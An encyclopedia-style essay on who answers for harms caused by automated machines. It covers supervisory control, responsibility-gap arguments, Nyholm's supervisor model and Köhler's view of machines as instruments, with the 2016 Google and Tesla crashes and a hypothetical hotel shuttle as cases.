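# Humans as answerable supervisors of automated machines

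## What it means to supervise a machine and to answer for it

Many machines now keep working after the person who switched them on has turned to something else. Cars steer themselves along motorways, software trades shares, and chatbots draft documents that lawyers file in court. When one of these machines causes harm, the people affected want to know who must answer for it. The philosopher Sven Nyholm has argued most fully for the supervisor model, which holds that the humans who initiate, supervise and manage a machine's activity are answerable for what it does, much as a manager answers for a team. Other writers hold the maker responsible, treat the machine as simply a tool of its user, or conclude that in some cases no one is responsible.

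Hardly anyone in the debate expects the machine itself to be answerable. On a slide in a 1979 presentation, IBM argued that because "a computer can never be held accountable", it must never make a management decision. But computers now make high-stakes decisions in a growing range of fields, as *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) points out.

### Supervisory control

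Engineers call the human's part in such arrangements supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to develop the idea, and in 1983 he chaired a workshop on it for the US National Research Council. The workshop's report, *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), describes one or more people who set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer runs the process through its own sensors and motors. The report traces the term to a close analogy with the supervisor of a human staff, who gives general directions, leaves the staff to turn them into detailed actions, and gets back a summary of the results. The engineers used this analogy to describe the supervisor's job, not to settle who is to blame.

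A supervisor's job has five parts: planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. Take the lifts in an office tower. The building manager plans by deciding that short waits at nine in the morning matter more than saving electricity. She then instructs the controller, for example to return empty cars to the ground floor until ten. Someone at the front desk monitors a panel that shows where the cars are, and intervenes if a car stalls by taking it out of service. At the end of the month, the manager learns from the log that queues form at lunchtime, and she plans again. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, adds a step between monitoring and intervening, which is discovering that the machine has failed or finished. This step is worth separating from monitoring because a person can watch a panel all day and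 still miss a failure.

In a small building one person may do everything, but in a large one the work is divided. The manager sets goals, limits and conditions of use, and may be absent when an accident happens. The supervisor watches the machine and can stop it or take over, but may have had no say in how it was set up.

How much a supervisor can do depends on her place in the control loop. An old-fashioned lift attendant is in the loop, since the car does not move until she works the control. If the lift has automatic doors, she is on the loop, because the doors close by themselves and she can only prevent it. This is Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case of supervisory control, an operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open". When a computer assigns sixteen cars to calls from ninety floors, no one can approve or veto an assignment while the computer makes it. The humans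 are then out of the loop, although they can change the settings afterwards. The same distinction applies to weapons, where more is at stake. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues against out-of-the-loop weapons, which would select and attack targets with no human intervention.

Sheridan and Hennessy accept that a supervisor cannot be aware of every event in a complex system at once, and might not be able to take in everything relevant to a decision even if she had it all in front of her. They therefore ask designers to build systems that alert her to failures and suggest what to do. Sheridan, in *Automation*, a short undated text, lists "diffusion and abandonment of responsibility" among the ways automation can alienate the people who work with it.

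### Causing, answering, blame and liability

Suppose a lift door closes on a passenger's hand. The motor and the software caused the injury, and so, less directly, did the manager who chose how long the door stays open. We can't tell who should answer for the injury from its causes alone. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, compares two imagined scientists who each kill their colleagues by dropping a tube of poison. One stumbles after a fly gets in her eye, and the other drops the tube on purpose. Only the second is a fit target for punishment.

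To be answerable is to owe an explanation and a justification. The manager owes the passenger an account of why she chose that setting, even if the account clears her. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call this moral accountability and distinguish it from culpability, or blameworthiness. They consider accountability desirable because people who can answer one another's why-questions can make sense of their own conduct and take part in social life. The manager would also deserve blame if she had known that the door's sensor was broken and had left the lift running. Liability is a matter of law, and the building's owner may have to pay the passenger even if nobody did anything wrong.

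In ordinary human conduct, one person usually bears all four kinds of responsibility. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, gives the example of a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian: the driver caused the injury, deserves the blame, pays the compensation and goes to prison. Automation can separate these responsibilities, and much of the dispute about machines depends on which kind a writer has in mind.

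### The conditions that automation strains

Philosophers disagree about what moral responsibility requires, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) finds three conditions in most accounts. The person must have had some causal influence on the outcome, have known or been able to consider what her action might lead to, and have been free to act otherwise.

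Computing makes the first condition hard to check because so many people contribute to what a machine does. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. According to the encyclopedia, investigators found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports, and could not easily blame any one person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It differs from a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no one is responsible, although a human who had done the same would be. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates the difference with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized in 1987 with its doors open, killing nearly 200 people. Several people were responsible for that disaster,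 but it was hard to find out how much responsibility each one bore. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish the two problems less sharply. They think that a large bureaucracy can cause a harm for which no one is to blame, even when it uses no machines that learn.

Computers undermine the knowledge condition most. Users see a small part of what a computer does and seldom know how it does it. They also pay less attention as they adapt to it. One Therac-25 operator testified that she had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and so she ignored the one that mattered. People watching a machine that almost never fails also gradually stop paying attention (automation complacency).

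A fast enough machine leaves its supervisor no time to act otherwise. She is then hardly free to do so, even if she seems to be because nobody is coercing her.

### Three arguments for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the problem its name. Matthias starts from the ordinary rule for machines, under which the operator is responsible for the results while a machine works as its maker specified, because she knows from the manual what to expect, and the maker is responsible when it departs from the specification. For example, a man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

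A machine that learns on the job upsets this rule, because no manual can list what it will do next. Matthias has a lift example of his own. An adaptive controller learns the traffic in a tower by trial and error, which means that some error is a condition of its working at all and not a defect. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer might be at fault for failing to warn buyers, but it could not have foreseen or averted this particular failure. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

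1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it, and control of this kind requires being able to predict the machine's behaviour.
2. Some machines change their own rules as they work, so that neither maker nor operator can sufficiently predict or control what they do.
3. No other human has that control either.

It is therefore unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of the things these machines do. Matthias adds that society will not give up the machines, because simple programs with fixed rules cannot do the same work.

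The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Matthias says that a responsible person is one who can explain her intentions and beliefs, or else one who is open to resentment and praise, and he mostly declines to separate moral from legal responsibility. Being unable to predict a machine greatly weakens the case for blaming its owner, but it has less effect on her ability to explain herself. The owner of the tower can still say why she bought a learning controller and what tests she asked for. Matthias also dismisses statistical knowledge because a figure such as "97% of elevators" running close to their best is no guarantee against error. That seems too quick, since someone who knows how often a machine fails, and how badly, knows enough to be reckless with it.

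*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) argues for a responsibility gap by ruling out each party who might be held responsible. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The machine does not mistake its target, and it has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it when a machine makes the decision.

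1. A just war requires that someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have disclosed the risk, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The commander is not responsible, because orders influence the machine's choice of target but do not determine it.
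4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility requires that punishment be possible, punishment requires suffering, and the machine cannot suffer.
5. There is no one else.

Sparrow concludes that no one is responsible for what autonomous weapons do, and that it is therefore wrong to send them to war. He compares them with child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but cannot fittingly be punished for them. An army could still blame the commanding officer, but Sparrow thinks this would risk a grave injustice.

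Sparrow's third premise is the most open to challenge. He concedes that if "autonomous" means only that a weapon sometimes does unexpected things, the weapon may be close enough to long-range artillery, and an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. The commander escapes responsibility only if the machine really chooses what it does. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, takes up a distinction from the legal scholar Neha Jain. A strongly autonomous machine acts for reasons of its own, in the light of its own experience. An emergently autonomous machine is hard to predict because its behaviour depends on sensor data and on learning from probabilities. Matthias's argument requires only emergent autonomy, whereas Sparrow's case for excusing the commander requires something much closer to strong autonomy.

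Danaher's own argument, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, concerns punishment and nothing else. He thinks that the law can deal with compensation fairly easily, by making one party pay for what another does, by dropping the need to prove fault, or through insurance funds. A retribution gap, a harm that people want to see punished when no one deserves the punishment, is harder to close:

1. When an agent causes a moral harm, people look for someone who deserves to suffer for it, either the agent or someone with responsibility for the agent.
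2. As robots do more, they will cause more such harms.
3. So people will want to punish robots, or those who made and programmed them.
4. Often neither the robots nor those people will deserve it.
5. Where people look for a deserving target and none exists, there is a retribution gap.

Danaher argues that the spread of robots will open a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves the punishment. To show that people want retribution, he relies on psychological experiments in which they punish in proportion to wrongdoing and blameworthiness, even when they say they care more about deterrence. Someone who believes strictly that punishment must be deserved might reply that if nobody deserves it, nothing has gone wrong when nobody receives it. Danaher accepts this point but warns that people may pick a scapegoat, or lose faith in courts that cannot give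 them a culprit.

The fourth premise makes it hard to fill the gap with a supervisor, because Danaher counts a person as deserving retribution only for intention, recklessness or gross negligence. A supervisor whose attention slipped for a few seconds might be answerable for an accident, and even liable, but would not deserve retribution, so the gap would remain.

### When no one can watch

Supervision looks like a way round the first two arguments, because a supervisor has to notice what a machine is doing and be able to stop it, but does not have to predict what it will do. The lift attendant can press the button without knowing which passenger the door will close on next. Sparrow concedes a similar point, that the problem goes away for the short to medium term if a human must approve every use of lethal force. He doubts that armies will keep to this requirement, because combat is speeding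 up past human reaction times, enemies can attack the radio link to the operator, and a country that drops the requirement gains an advantage over those that keep it. He also points out that a pilot with the final say may be relying on a computer to tell friend from foe.

Matthias had made the more general objection three years earlier. He wrote that human experts cannot supervise a growing number of machines, either in principle or for economic reasons. Some machines have better information than the operator, such as a radar-based flight control system, or a program that diagnoses lung cancer in a rural district with no senior pathologist. Others are too fast and handle too many variables for anyone to control in real time, such as the computer of a nuclear power plant or a group of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. He thought that putting a human expert beside every machine would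 be self-defeating, because nobody would need the machines if the experts were available.

He is right about the single action but less convincing about the whole system. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, automatic safeguards respond to extreme emergencies before a person could, but human supervisors take the follow-up actions and manage the less threatening failures entirely. Matthias's executive stood on the 34th floor for half an hour and missed his meeting, but that was plenty of time for someone at a front desk to notice and send up an elevator. If no one was at the desk, or there was no override, then somebody decided to run the building that way and can be asked why. The hard cases are those in which the harm is complete before any person could have reacted, because the only human decisions left to examine are those made before the machine started.

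## Nyholm's proposal: the machine as a supervised collaborator

Sparrow excuses the commander of an autonomous weapon because the machine makes its own choices. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) argues that people who reason this way credit machines with far too much independence. He agrees that self-driving cars and military robots are fairly sophisticated agents. But he sees them as junior partners of the people who initiate, supervise and manage their actions, and he holds those people responsible for the results. He thinks the debate should be about which of these people is most responsible.

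### Two crashes in 2016

Nyholm starts from two accidents to which the companies involved responded in opposite ways.

On 14 February 2016, a Google self-driving car was preparing to turn right on El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, when it met sandbags around a storm drain. It stopped, let some traffic pass, and then edged back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 miles per hour, where it hit the side of a bus travelling at 15. No one was injured. Google described the crash in a monthly report, *Scenes from the streets* (2016), which its successor company, Waymo, still hosts. The software had detected the bus but predicted that it would give way, and the test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same. The broadcaster DW reported that state law required the driver to sit in front, ready to grab the wheel. But according to Lincoln Daily News, the car hit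 the bus only three seconds after this misjudgement.

Google conceded that "we clearly bear some responsibility", reasoning that there would have been no collision if its car had stayed still. Nyholm says Google had never made such a concession after earlier collisions. Google then called the crash a misunderstanding of the kind that human drivers have every day. So it admitted a causal role and changed its software, but did not accept blame.

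The second crash, on 7 May, was fatal. A Tesla Model S with its Autopilot system on drove at 74 miles per hour into the side of a truck that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no sign that the car had detected the truck. According to its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was active for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time the system registered the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. A message telling him to hold the wheel appeared seven times, and six times a chime followed. He last touched the controls nearly two minutes before the crash, to set the car's speed.

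Nyholm quotes Tesla as saying that the customer is "always in control and responsible", but the press reported different words. Traffic Technology Today and Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. opens investigation in Tesla* both quote a notice that appears when drivers activate Autopilot, which reads in part "you need to maintain control and responsibility for your vehicle". This wording makes a weaker case for Tesla than Nyholm's version does, because telling drivers to keep control doesn't show that they had it.

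Tesla also promised better sensors, and Nyholm takes this as a partial admission that the car was a cause of the death. In September 2016 the company sent new software to the whole fleet. According to the NTSB, the update shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before getting a warning. After three warnings, automatic steering switched off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car.

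### The ladder of agency

To determine how independent such machines are, Nyholm ranks agents by what they can do and leaves aside whether they have intentions. He describes four kinds of agency. An agent can have any of these in a limited domain, such as traffic, without having it elsewhere.

1. Basic agency is the pursuit of a goal in response to the surroundings. Nyholm borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, a robot that roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
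2. Principled agency adds rules about how the agent may pursue the goal. A footballer has it when she tries to score without using her hands.
3. Supervised and deferential agency, or supervised agency for short, adds an authority who can stop the agent or take over. The footballer plays under a referee.
4. Responsible agency is the ability to understand criticism of one's conduct, and to defend the conduct or change it on the basis of principles. Responsible agents deal with each other on a fairly equal footing, because each owes the other reasons.

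A self-driving car has the first kind, since it steers towards a destination using its sensors and an internal model of the road. It has the second because its makers program it to obey traffic rules. It has the third because a person in the car, or the engineers who monitor and update it, can always overrule it. It lacks the fourth because it cannot discuss its reasons or take responsibility for what it did (a chatbot is a harder case, since it can at least produce reasons). Nyholm compares the car with a small child, who can cross the room to her toys, follow rules and defer to her parents, but cannot yet debate whether the rules are right.

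The first two rungs of the ladder describe a machine's abilities, but the third also describes the people around it. If the passenger falls asleep and the maker goes out of business, the same car with the same software is no longer under anyone's supervision. Nyholm's "supervision" also covers two different jobs, and the ladder puts the car on the same rung whichever one people are doing. A passenger with her hands near the wheel is a supervisor who may be able to prevent an imminent crash, whereas an engineer who sends out new software next month is a manager who can only prevent later ones.

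### The child with the rake

An agent under supervision might still be acting for itself. Suppose a child plays with her toys while her parents watch. They could stop her, but she is playing because she wants to, and Nyholm calls this individual agency. Now suppose a parent tells the child to rake the leaves and watches to make sure she does it properly. The child is serving a goal the parent set. Nyholm counts the raking as something the two of them do together, even if the child does most of the work.

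Like the child with the rake, a car always pursues goals that other people set. Someone who needs groceries chooses the destination, while designers and lawmakers set the goals for safety and traffic rules. A military robot likewise serves the aims of its commanding officers. Because a car never sets out on a trip of its own, Nyholm concludes that it cannot act individually at all, though even a small child can.

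A machine may be a tool rather than a collaborator, but the point about initiative holds either way, and a person who sets a machine a task is responsible for that task. But the task rarely specifies the action that causes harm. Nobody at Google told the car to pull out in front of a bus. People gave it a route and some rules, and the software worked out the rest. Nyholm therefore also needs to show that responsibility for the task extends to what happens while the machine carries it out.

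### A bank robbery, two cars and two weapons

Nyholm takes that step with an example in which an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would start giving orders if necessary. He argues that we would hold the adult responsible because the adult initiates and manages the robbery and, unlike the child, is a fully responsible agent.

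The bank robbery example is persuasive partly because the adult wants the robbery to happen, whereas in most car crashes nobody wants the harm. A closer comparison would be a child who is raking leaves on her father's instructions and swings the rake, hitting a neighbour in the eye. The father owes the neighbour an explanation, and a court might make him pay. Whether he deserves blame depends on whether she had swung the rake before and whether he had time to stop her. The robbery example shows that someone can be responsible for what another agent does, but not that whoever is in charge is to blame for every accident.

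Nyholm then describes two cars. In the first, modelled on the Tesla, the traveller supervises the driving and would take over or give new instructions if necessary, so the traveller is responsible. In the second, modelled on the Google car, the designers and makers monitor the car's performance and regularly update it to drive as they think it should, so they are mainly responsible.

Nyholm's two weapons examples raise the same issue. If commanding officers set a robot's goals and will stop using it when it fails to achieve them, the officers are responsible. If designers also watch whether the officers are satisfied and adjust the robot to suit them, both groups bear significant responsibility, and Nyholm leaves open who bears more. He grants that there might be a real responsibility gap if a robot appeared out of nowhere on a battlefield and joined in the fighting, but real robots are there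 because engineers and officers put them there.

The descriptions of the two cars each fit both crashes to some extent. Google's car had a test driver who could take over, and Tesla collected data from its cars and changed their software. The important difference was that Google's test driver and engineers belonged to one organisation, which could accept responsibility without first deciding which of them bore it. In Florida the man at the wheel was a customer, so Tesla did not itself accept any responsibility it assigned to him.

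The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Florida crash was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed, because it let the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against. The board does not assign fault or liability, so these findings do not settle who was to blame, but they show that Nyholm's case is much simpler than the real one. His traveller is actively supervising the car, which the real driver was not, and the truck driver was not part of the collaboration between human and car.

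The Google crash was a different kind of failure. The test driver was paying attention and could have intervened, but had made the same wrong prediction as the software. Even an alert supervisor has no reason to overrule a machine when she shares its mistake.

### Five questions for finding the responsible human

Nyholm does not expect one answer to fit every case. He proposes that we ask:

1. Under whose supervision and control is the car operating?
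2. Who can start it, take over from it or at least stop it?
3. Whose preferences about driving style does it follow?
4. Who is better placed to observe how it actually behaves on the road?
5. Who understands how it works, at least in outline?

Nyholm asks the same questions about military robots. He adds that responsibility can come from owning a machine or holding a certain role, so a person may bear some responsibility for a machine without directly controlling it.

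One strength of this approach is that it does not excuse people merely because they could not predict what a machine would do. Nyholm imagines someone who chooses to use equipment that she knows is dangerous and that runs on a randomising algorithm. She can neither predict nor control it, yet she is responsible for the harm it causes. He infers that unpredictability threatens human responsibility only when it comes from a machine that is an agent in its own right. This is a good reply to Matthias, who held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict it. But the reply works best for equipment with a known danger. Someone who buys a learning lift controller with a long safe record has taken a much smaller risk and deserves correspondingly less blame if it fails.

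The model also draws on existing practices, since parents and officers already answer for others whose every move they do not dictate. Nyholm quotes a 2012 report by the US military's Defense Science Board, which found no fully autonomous systems, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers". He contrasts his approach with a proposal from the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, who would treat all users of self-driving cars as a community that creates a risk, and make them pay through a tax or compulsory insurance. They think it unfair to blame the individual user for an accident, because accidents are too rare for her to stay alert for them and only bad luck separates her from the other users. Nyholm worries that this would leave people with nobody to punish, though his own model gives them somebody only when a supervisor or manager deserves punishment.

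Nyholm restricts the model to machines that people can control, "even if only indirectly", and can update or at least stop. He accepts that people might lose control of advanced robots, and that real responsibility gaps could then appear. But he does not want that possibility to shape what we say about the cars and weapons we can control, and he thinks we must build only machines that meet these conditions.

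The size of this exception depends on what counts as indirect control. If the power to update a machine is enough, the model covers nearly every machine in use, including one that does its harm in a millisecond. But an update cannot prevent the accident that prompted it. The engineers' power to change the software gives them a duty to explain how the car drives and to fix it. It does not follow that any of them could have prevented this crash.

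### When owner and maker are not a team

In *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, Roos de Jong (2019) accepts that self-driving cars do not act independently of humans but denies that this closes the gaps. De Jong points out that one person may be able to stop a car, another to update it and a third to watch it, while the car drives the way a fourth prefers. The five questions then have different people as their answers.

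Nyholm had seen a version of this problem. When a privately owned car drives to the grocery store, its owner sets the goal, but the company that monitors and updates the car determines the means. He calls the question of who is then most responsible very difficult and does not try to settle it. De Jong argues that the owner and the car form one collaboration, and the programmers and the car form another. The owner and the programmers have different goals, perhaps conflicting interests, and no common chain of command. This makes the case harder than Nyholm's other examples, in which one adult was in charge of the robbery and one army was in charge of the weapon.

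The difficulty resembles the problem of many hands, which the Therac-25 investigators faced. Sometimes it seems right to hold a group responsible but none of its members. De Jong thinks self-driving cars make this worse, because one car can take part in several collaborations at once and because scattered networks of firms develop the parts and software.

Llorca Albareda (2025) goes further in *Uncovering the gap*, arguing that the responsibility gap for new AI systems reduces to the problem of many hands and collective agency. If so, how people organise themselves around a machine matters more than how independent the machine is.

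### A shuttle with five answers

Suppose a hotel leases a driverless shuttle. A remote operator monitors eight shuttles, including this one, and can send it new instructions. The passenger, a hotel guest, has an emergency stop button. The hotel's transport manager has chosen a "prompt" driving style, which makes the shuttle accept smaller gaps in traffic. An analyst at the leasing firm receives a recording of every near miss, and an engineer at the manufacturer maintains the software. One evening the shuttle pulls out in front of a motorcyclist, who crashes two seconds later and breaks a leg.

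| Nyholm's question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who supervises and controls the shuttle? | The remote operator |
| Who can stop it at once? | The guest |
| Whose preferences about driving style does it follow? | The hotel's transport manager |
| Who is best placed to observe how it behaves on the road? | The leasing firm's analyst |
| Who understands how it works? | The manufacturer's engineer |

Each of the five has an answer to give, so we can't tell who is most to blame by counting answers. If, over the previous month, the analyst recorded nine near misses with motorcycles and sent them to the engineer, who put off the repair because another project was late, the engineer is the most blameworthy. The transport manager must explain why she chose the setting and whether anyone had told her what it did. The operator must explain where she was looking, and her employer must explain why she had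 eight shuttles to watch. The guest had a button but no duty to watch the road and no time to react, so she owes at most an account of what she saw.

In a different version of the case, there were no near misses, the manufacturer had tested the setting thoroughly and the operator was alert. Everyone could then give a good account of what they did, and perhaps nobody would deserve blame, though the leasing firm or the manufacturer might still be liable. But the answers in the table would be the same, so Nyholm's questions cannot establish by themselves who is most responsible. They identify people with some power over the machine or some knowledge of it, but not what each person knew about this danger or could have done about it in time.

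Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, would deny that the second version contains a responsibility gap. They argue that harms done by machines can be blameless, and that when they are not, the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. This does not settle the shuttle case, because a human driver who pulled out with so little room would normally be at fault, whereas with software driving, no one is to blame for the broken leg. The manager, the operator and the engineer still owe the motorcyclist an explanation. The supervisor model can therefore still tell us who is answerable, but it cannot guarantee that someone is blameworthy.

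Danaher's doubts about command responsibility apply to the part that fails. He considered a rule under which human commanders would take responsibility for whatever their robots do. He thought it might assign more blame than people consider deserved, might discourage the development of useful robots, and would be hard to impose on scattered organisations with no clear hierarchy. De Jong sets aside the worry about development, noting that Volvo, Google and Mercedes had already announced that they would accept full responsibility for collisions caused by their self-driving cars, but argues that the other two doubts count against Nyholm. De Jong reads Nyholm as favouring something like strict liability for commanders. That goes beyond what Nyholm wrote, since he mentions command responsibility in passing and proposes no legal rule.

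De Jong considers whether Nyholm could avoid blaming one commander too much by dividing the blame among everyone responsible, and objects that the shares might not add up to an amount that fits the harm. But shared blame does not always have to be divided, since two people who plan a murder together are each fully to blame for it. De Jong's objection is stronger when several people's small mistakes together cause a death. None of them did anything as bad as the result, which leaves a retribution gap that the supervisor model cannot fill.

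### Nyholm's later view

Nyholm restated the model in his 2020 book *Humans and Robots*. According to a review, he again used the comparison with parents and sorted collaborations by who supervises the machine, switches it on, understands it and monitors it. He has since conceded more to his critics. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023), Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby argue that supervision and collaboration do not close the responsibility gap for medical systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect. In *The Future of Human Responsibility* (2025), Nyholm considers whether there are gaps to fill in praise as well as in blame.

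The 2023 paper centres on a radiologist who suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. The radiologist would have trusted his own judgement if he had worked alone.

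This radiologist is in a much better position than the driver of a car because he has time to think and can overrule the machine. But he lacks a good reason to overrule it. Lang and colleagues argue that he bears the ordinary responsibilities of a doctor but not all the responsibility for the misdiagnosis. They find it strange to blame him fully on the grounds that he collaborated, since collaborating normally means not acting alone. They suspect that people settle on him by elimination, because the AI cannot be blameworthy. This is a retreat from the 2017 paper, where the traveller was responsible because she supervised and could take over.

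They identify four duties that such a system may make impossible to fulfil: anticipating its errors, explaining its conclusions to patients, accounting for past harm, and preventing the same error from recurring. They propose that people take on these duties voluntarily. Hospitals and their staff would explain the system's conclusions and account for past harm, while programmers and their companies would anticipate errors and prevent them from recurring. Those who refused would not be blameworthy but would still be doing wrong, because they chose to make or use a system they knew would leave such gaps.

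If refusing is wrong, the undertaking is less voluntary than it sounds, and it comes close to the obligation to explain and justify, which the supervisor model already places on people. The radiologist cannot explain why the system classified the tumour as benign, but he can explain why he trusted it over himself, and the hospital can explain why it bought the system. The proposal improves on the five questions in one respect, by giving each party particular work to do without ranking them. Lang and colleagues think it may also suit armies and police forces, which have clear organisational structures, but is less plausible for self-driving cars.

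## Köhler's reply: the machine as an instrument or a trained animal

The philosopher Sebastian Köhler agrees with Nyholm about who is answerable for automated machines, but not about why. In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) accepts that automated cars and similar machines act under supervision, but he denies that a human and a machine therefore act together. In his view, the passenger uses the car much as a police officer uses a dog, and the passenger is answerable for the car as its user.

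Köhler calls machines minimal agents, which pursue goals but cannot be responsible for what they do. Even AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, is one, because it keeps track of the board, aims to win and picks moves that lead there.

### Walking together

Two friends out for a walk together may make the same movements as two strangers who happen to be walking down the street at the same pace. Philosophers of action mostly agree that the friends, unlike the strangers, share an intention, but they disagree about what sharing one involves. On Margaret Gilbert's account, the friends take on obligations to each other, which only a morally responsible being can do. John Searle treats "we intend" as a basic biological state. Both accounts rule machines out from the start, so Köhler turns to Michael Bratman's, the one most favorable to Nyholm.

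According to Bratman, Anna and Ben share an intention to walk round a lake if:

1. Anna intends that the two of them walk round the lake, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends that they do it because both of them intend it, and by way of plans that fit together. Anna may want coffee and Ben may want to be back by noon, as long as some walk would suit both.
3. All of this is out in the open, so that each knows it and knows that the other does.

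A passenger in an automated car intends to get home and to use the car to do so. The car, if it intends anything, intends to reach an address. Neither has to intend that they drive home together, so the first condition can fail. The other two then fail as well, because they concern an intention that neither has. The car still gets her home under supervision all the way, so supervision cannot be enough for acting together.

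Nyholm's own footballer supplies a simpler example, since the referee who supervises her is not trying to score with her.

Köhler leaves open whether someone could build a machine that meets Bratman's conditions, but he thinks most machines can do their jobs without meeting them. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies a similar test to newer AI agents, which plan their own steps towards a user's goal. These agents adjust to feedback and stay on a task through many exchanges, so they can look like partners. Yao calls this an illusion of shared activity, because the agents make no commitments and have no common knowledge with the user. The illusion can cause harm, because people who believe they have a competent partner check its work less.

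Köhler's argument is weakest where it relies on Bratman's conditions, which may be too strict. A two-year-old who helps her father carry the laundry probably has no beliefs about what he knows she knows, but most of us would say they carry it together. Nyholm could therefore adopt a looser idea of collaboration that includes toddlers and perhaps cars. He would then have to explain why this looser kind of collaboration makes the adult responsible for the result.

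### Adding a chain of command

A passenger and her car are not equals, and Köhler points out that Nyholm has elsewhere described their collaboration as hierarchical. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro extended Bratman's account to hierarchical groups, such as a head chef and a cook preparing a banquet. The chef intends the cook to include her orders in his plans and to change any plans that conflict with them. The cook intends to do this too, and both know that they have these intentions. Only the cook has to adjust his plans, whereas Anna and Ben each adjust to the other.

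This better describes a car that takes an address and finds a new route when its passenger changes her mind. But Shapiro still requires a shared intention in addition to authority. The chef and the cook must both intend that they prepare the banquet together, while the passenger and the car need not have any such intention.

Shapiro prefers a weaker requirement, that the members of a group accept a shared plan. Köhler answers that the car need not do this either. This answer is less convincing, because a car that takes instructions and revises its route to suit them might count as accepting a plan, depending on how much accepting requires.

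### Answering for a tool that acts

People already have rules about instruments, such as how carefully to use them, how much risk to impose on others and what to tell a buyer. Köhler thinks these rules explain who is responsible for a machine, and that it makes no difference if the instrument is itself an agent. He compares a person who uses a dog with a person who uses a machine that behaves at random, where the dog and the machine each have a five per cent chance of hurting a bystander. The dog has goals and the machine has none, but he sees no moral difference between the two users.

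Köhler reinterprets Nyholm's evidence in the same way. In his view, the adult in the bank robbery is responsible because she uses the child as an instrument, and Nyholm's five questions are the ones we would ask after an accident with any instrument.

Police dogs show how the rules work. Köhler discusses breeders, trainers and sellers together, but if we separate their jobs, the duties come out roughly like this:

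| Role | Duty for a police dog | Matching duty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Breeder | Breed dogs that suit the work | Build a system that suits the work |
| Trainer | Teach the dog its job, and make sure a handler can control it | Train the system for its job, give users reasonable control and add safeguards |
| Seller | Check the dog, warn the buyer of risks and see that handlers have training | Check the system, warn the customer and see that users have training |
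| Handler | Know the risks, keep the dog from hurting bystanders and never order needless harm | Know the risks, protect bystanders and make no changes that add to the danger |

Suppose a police dog bites a teenager at a fireworks display. The trainer is to blame if she never taught the dog to let go on command, and so is the breeder if he knew that the dog's parents panicked at loud bangs and didn't say so. The seller may have lost the trainer's warning about noise, or the handler may have read it and brought the dog anyway. If a security robot knocked the teenager over instead because the flashes blinded its camera, we would ask whether the developer had tested it with flashing lights, whether the supplier had passed on the results, and what the guard knew when he switched it on.

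Köhler's duties improve on Nyholm's five questions because they single out the engineer who put off the hotel shuttle's repair, which the questions could not do.

Köhler adds that people who make or use AI have stricter duties than people who train or use dogs, because they have more control and can assess the risks better. That is plausible for makers, who can run the same situation thousands of times before selling anything, but doubtful for users. A handler who has worked with a dog for years can often tell when it is about to bolt, but a passenger has no similar sense of what her car's software will do. Where users cannot judge the risk, makers should carry more of the duty.

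### When everyone was careful

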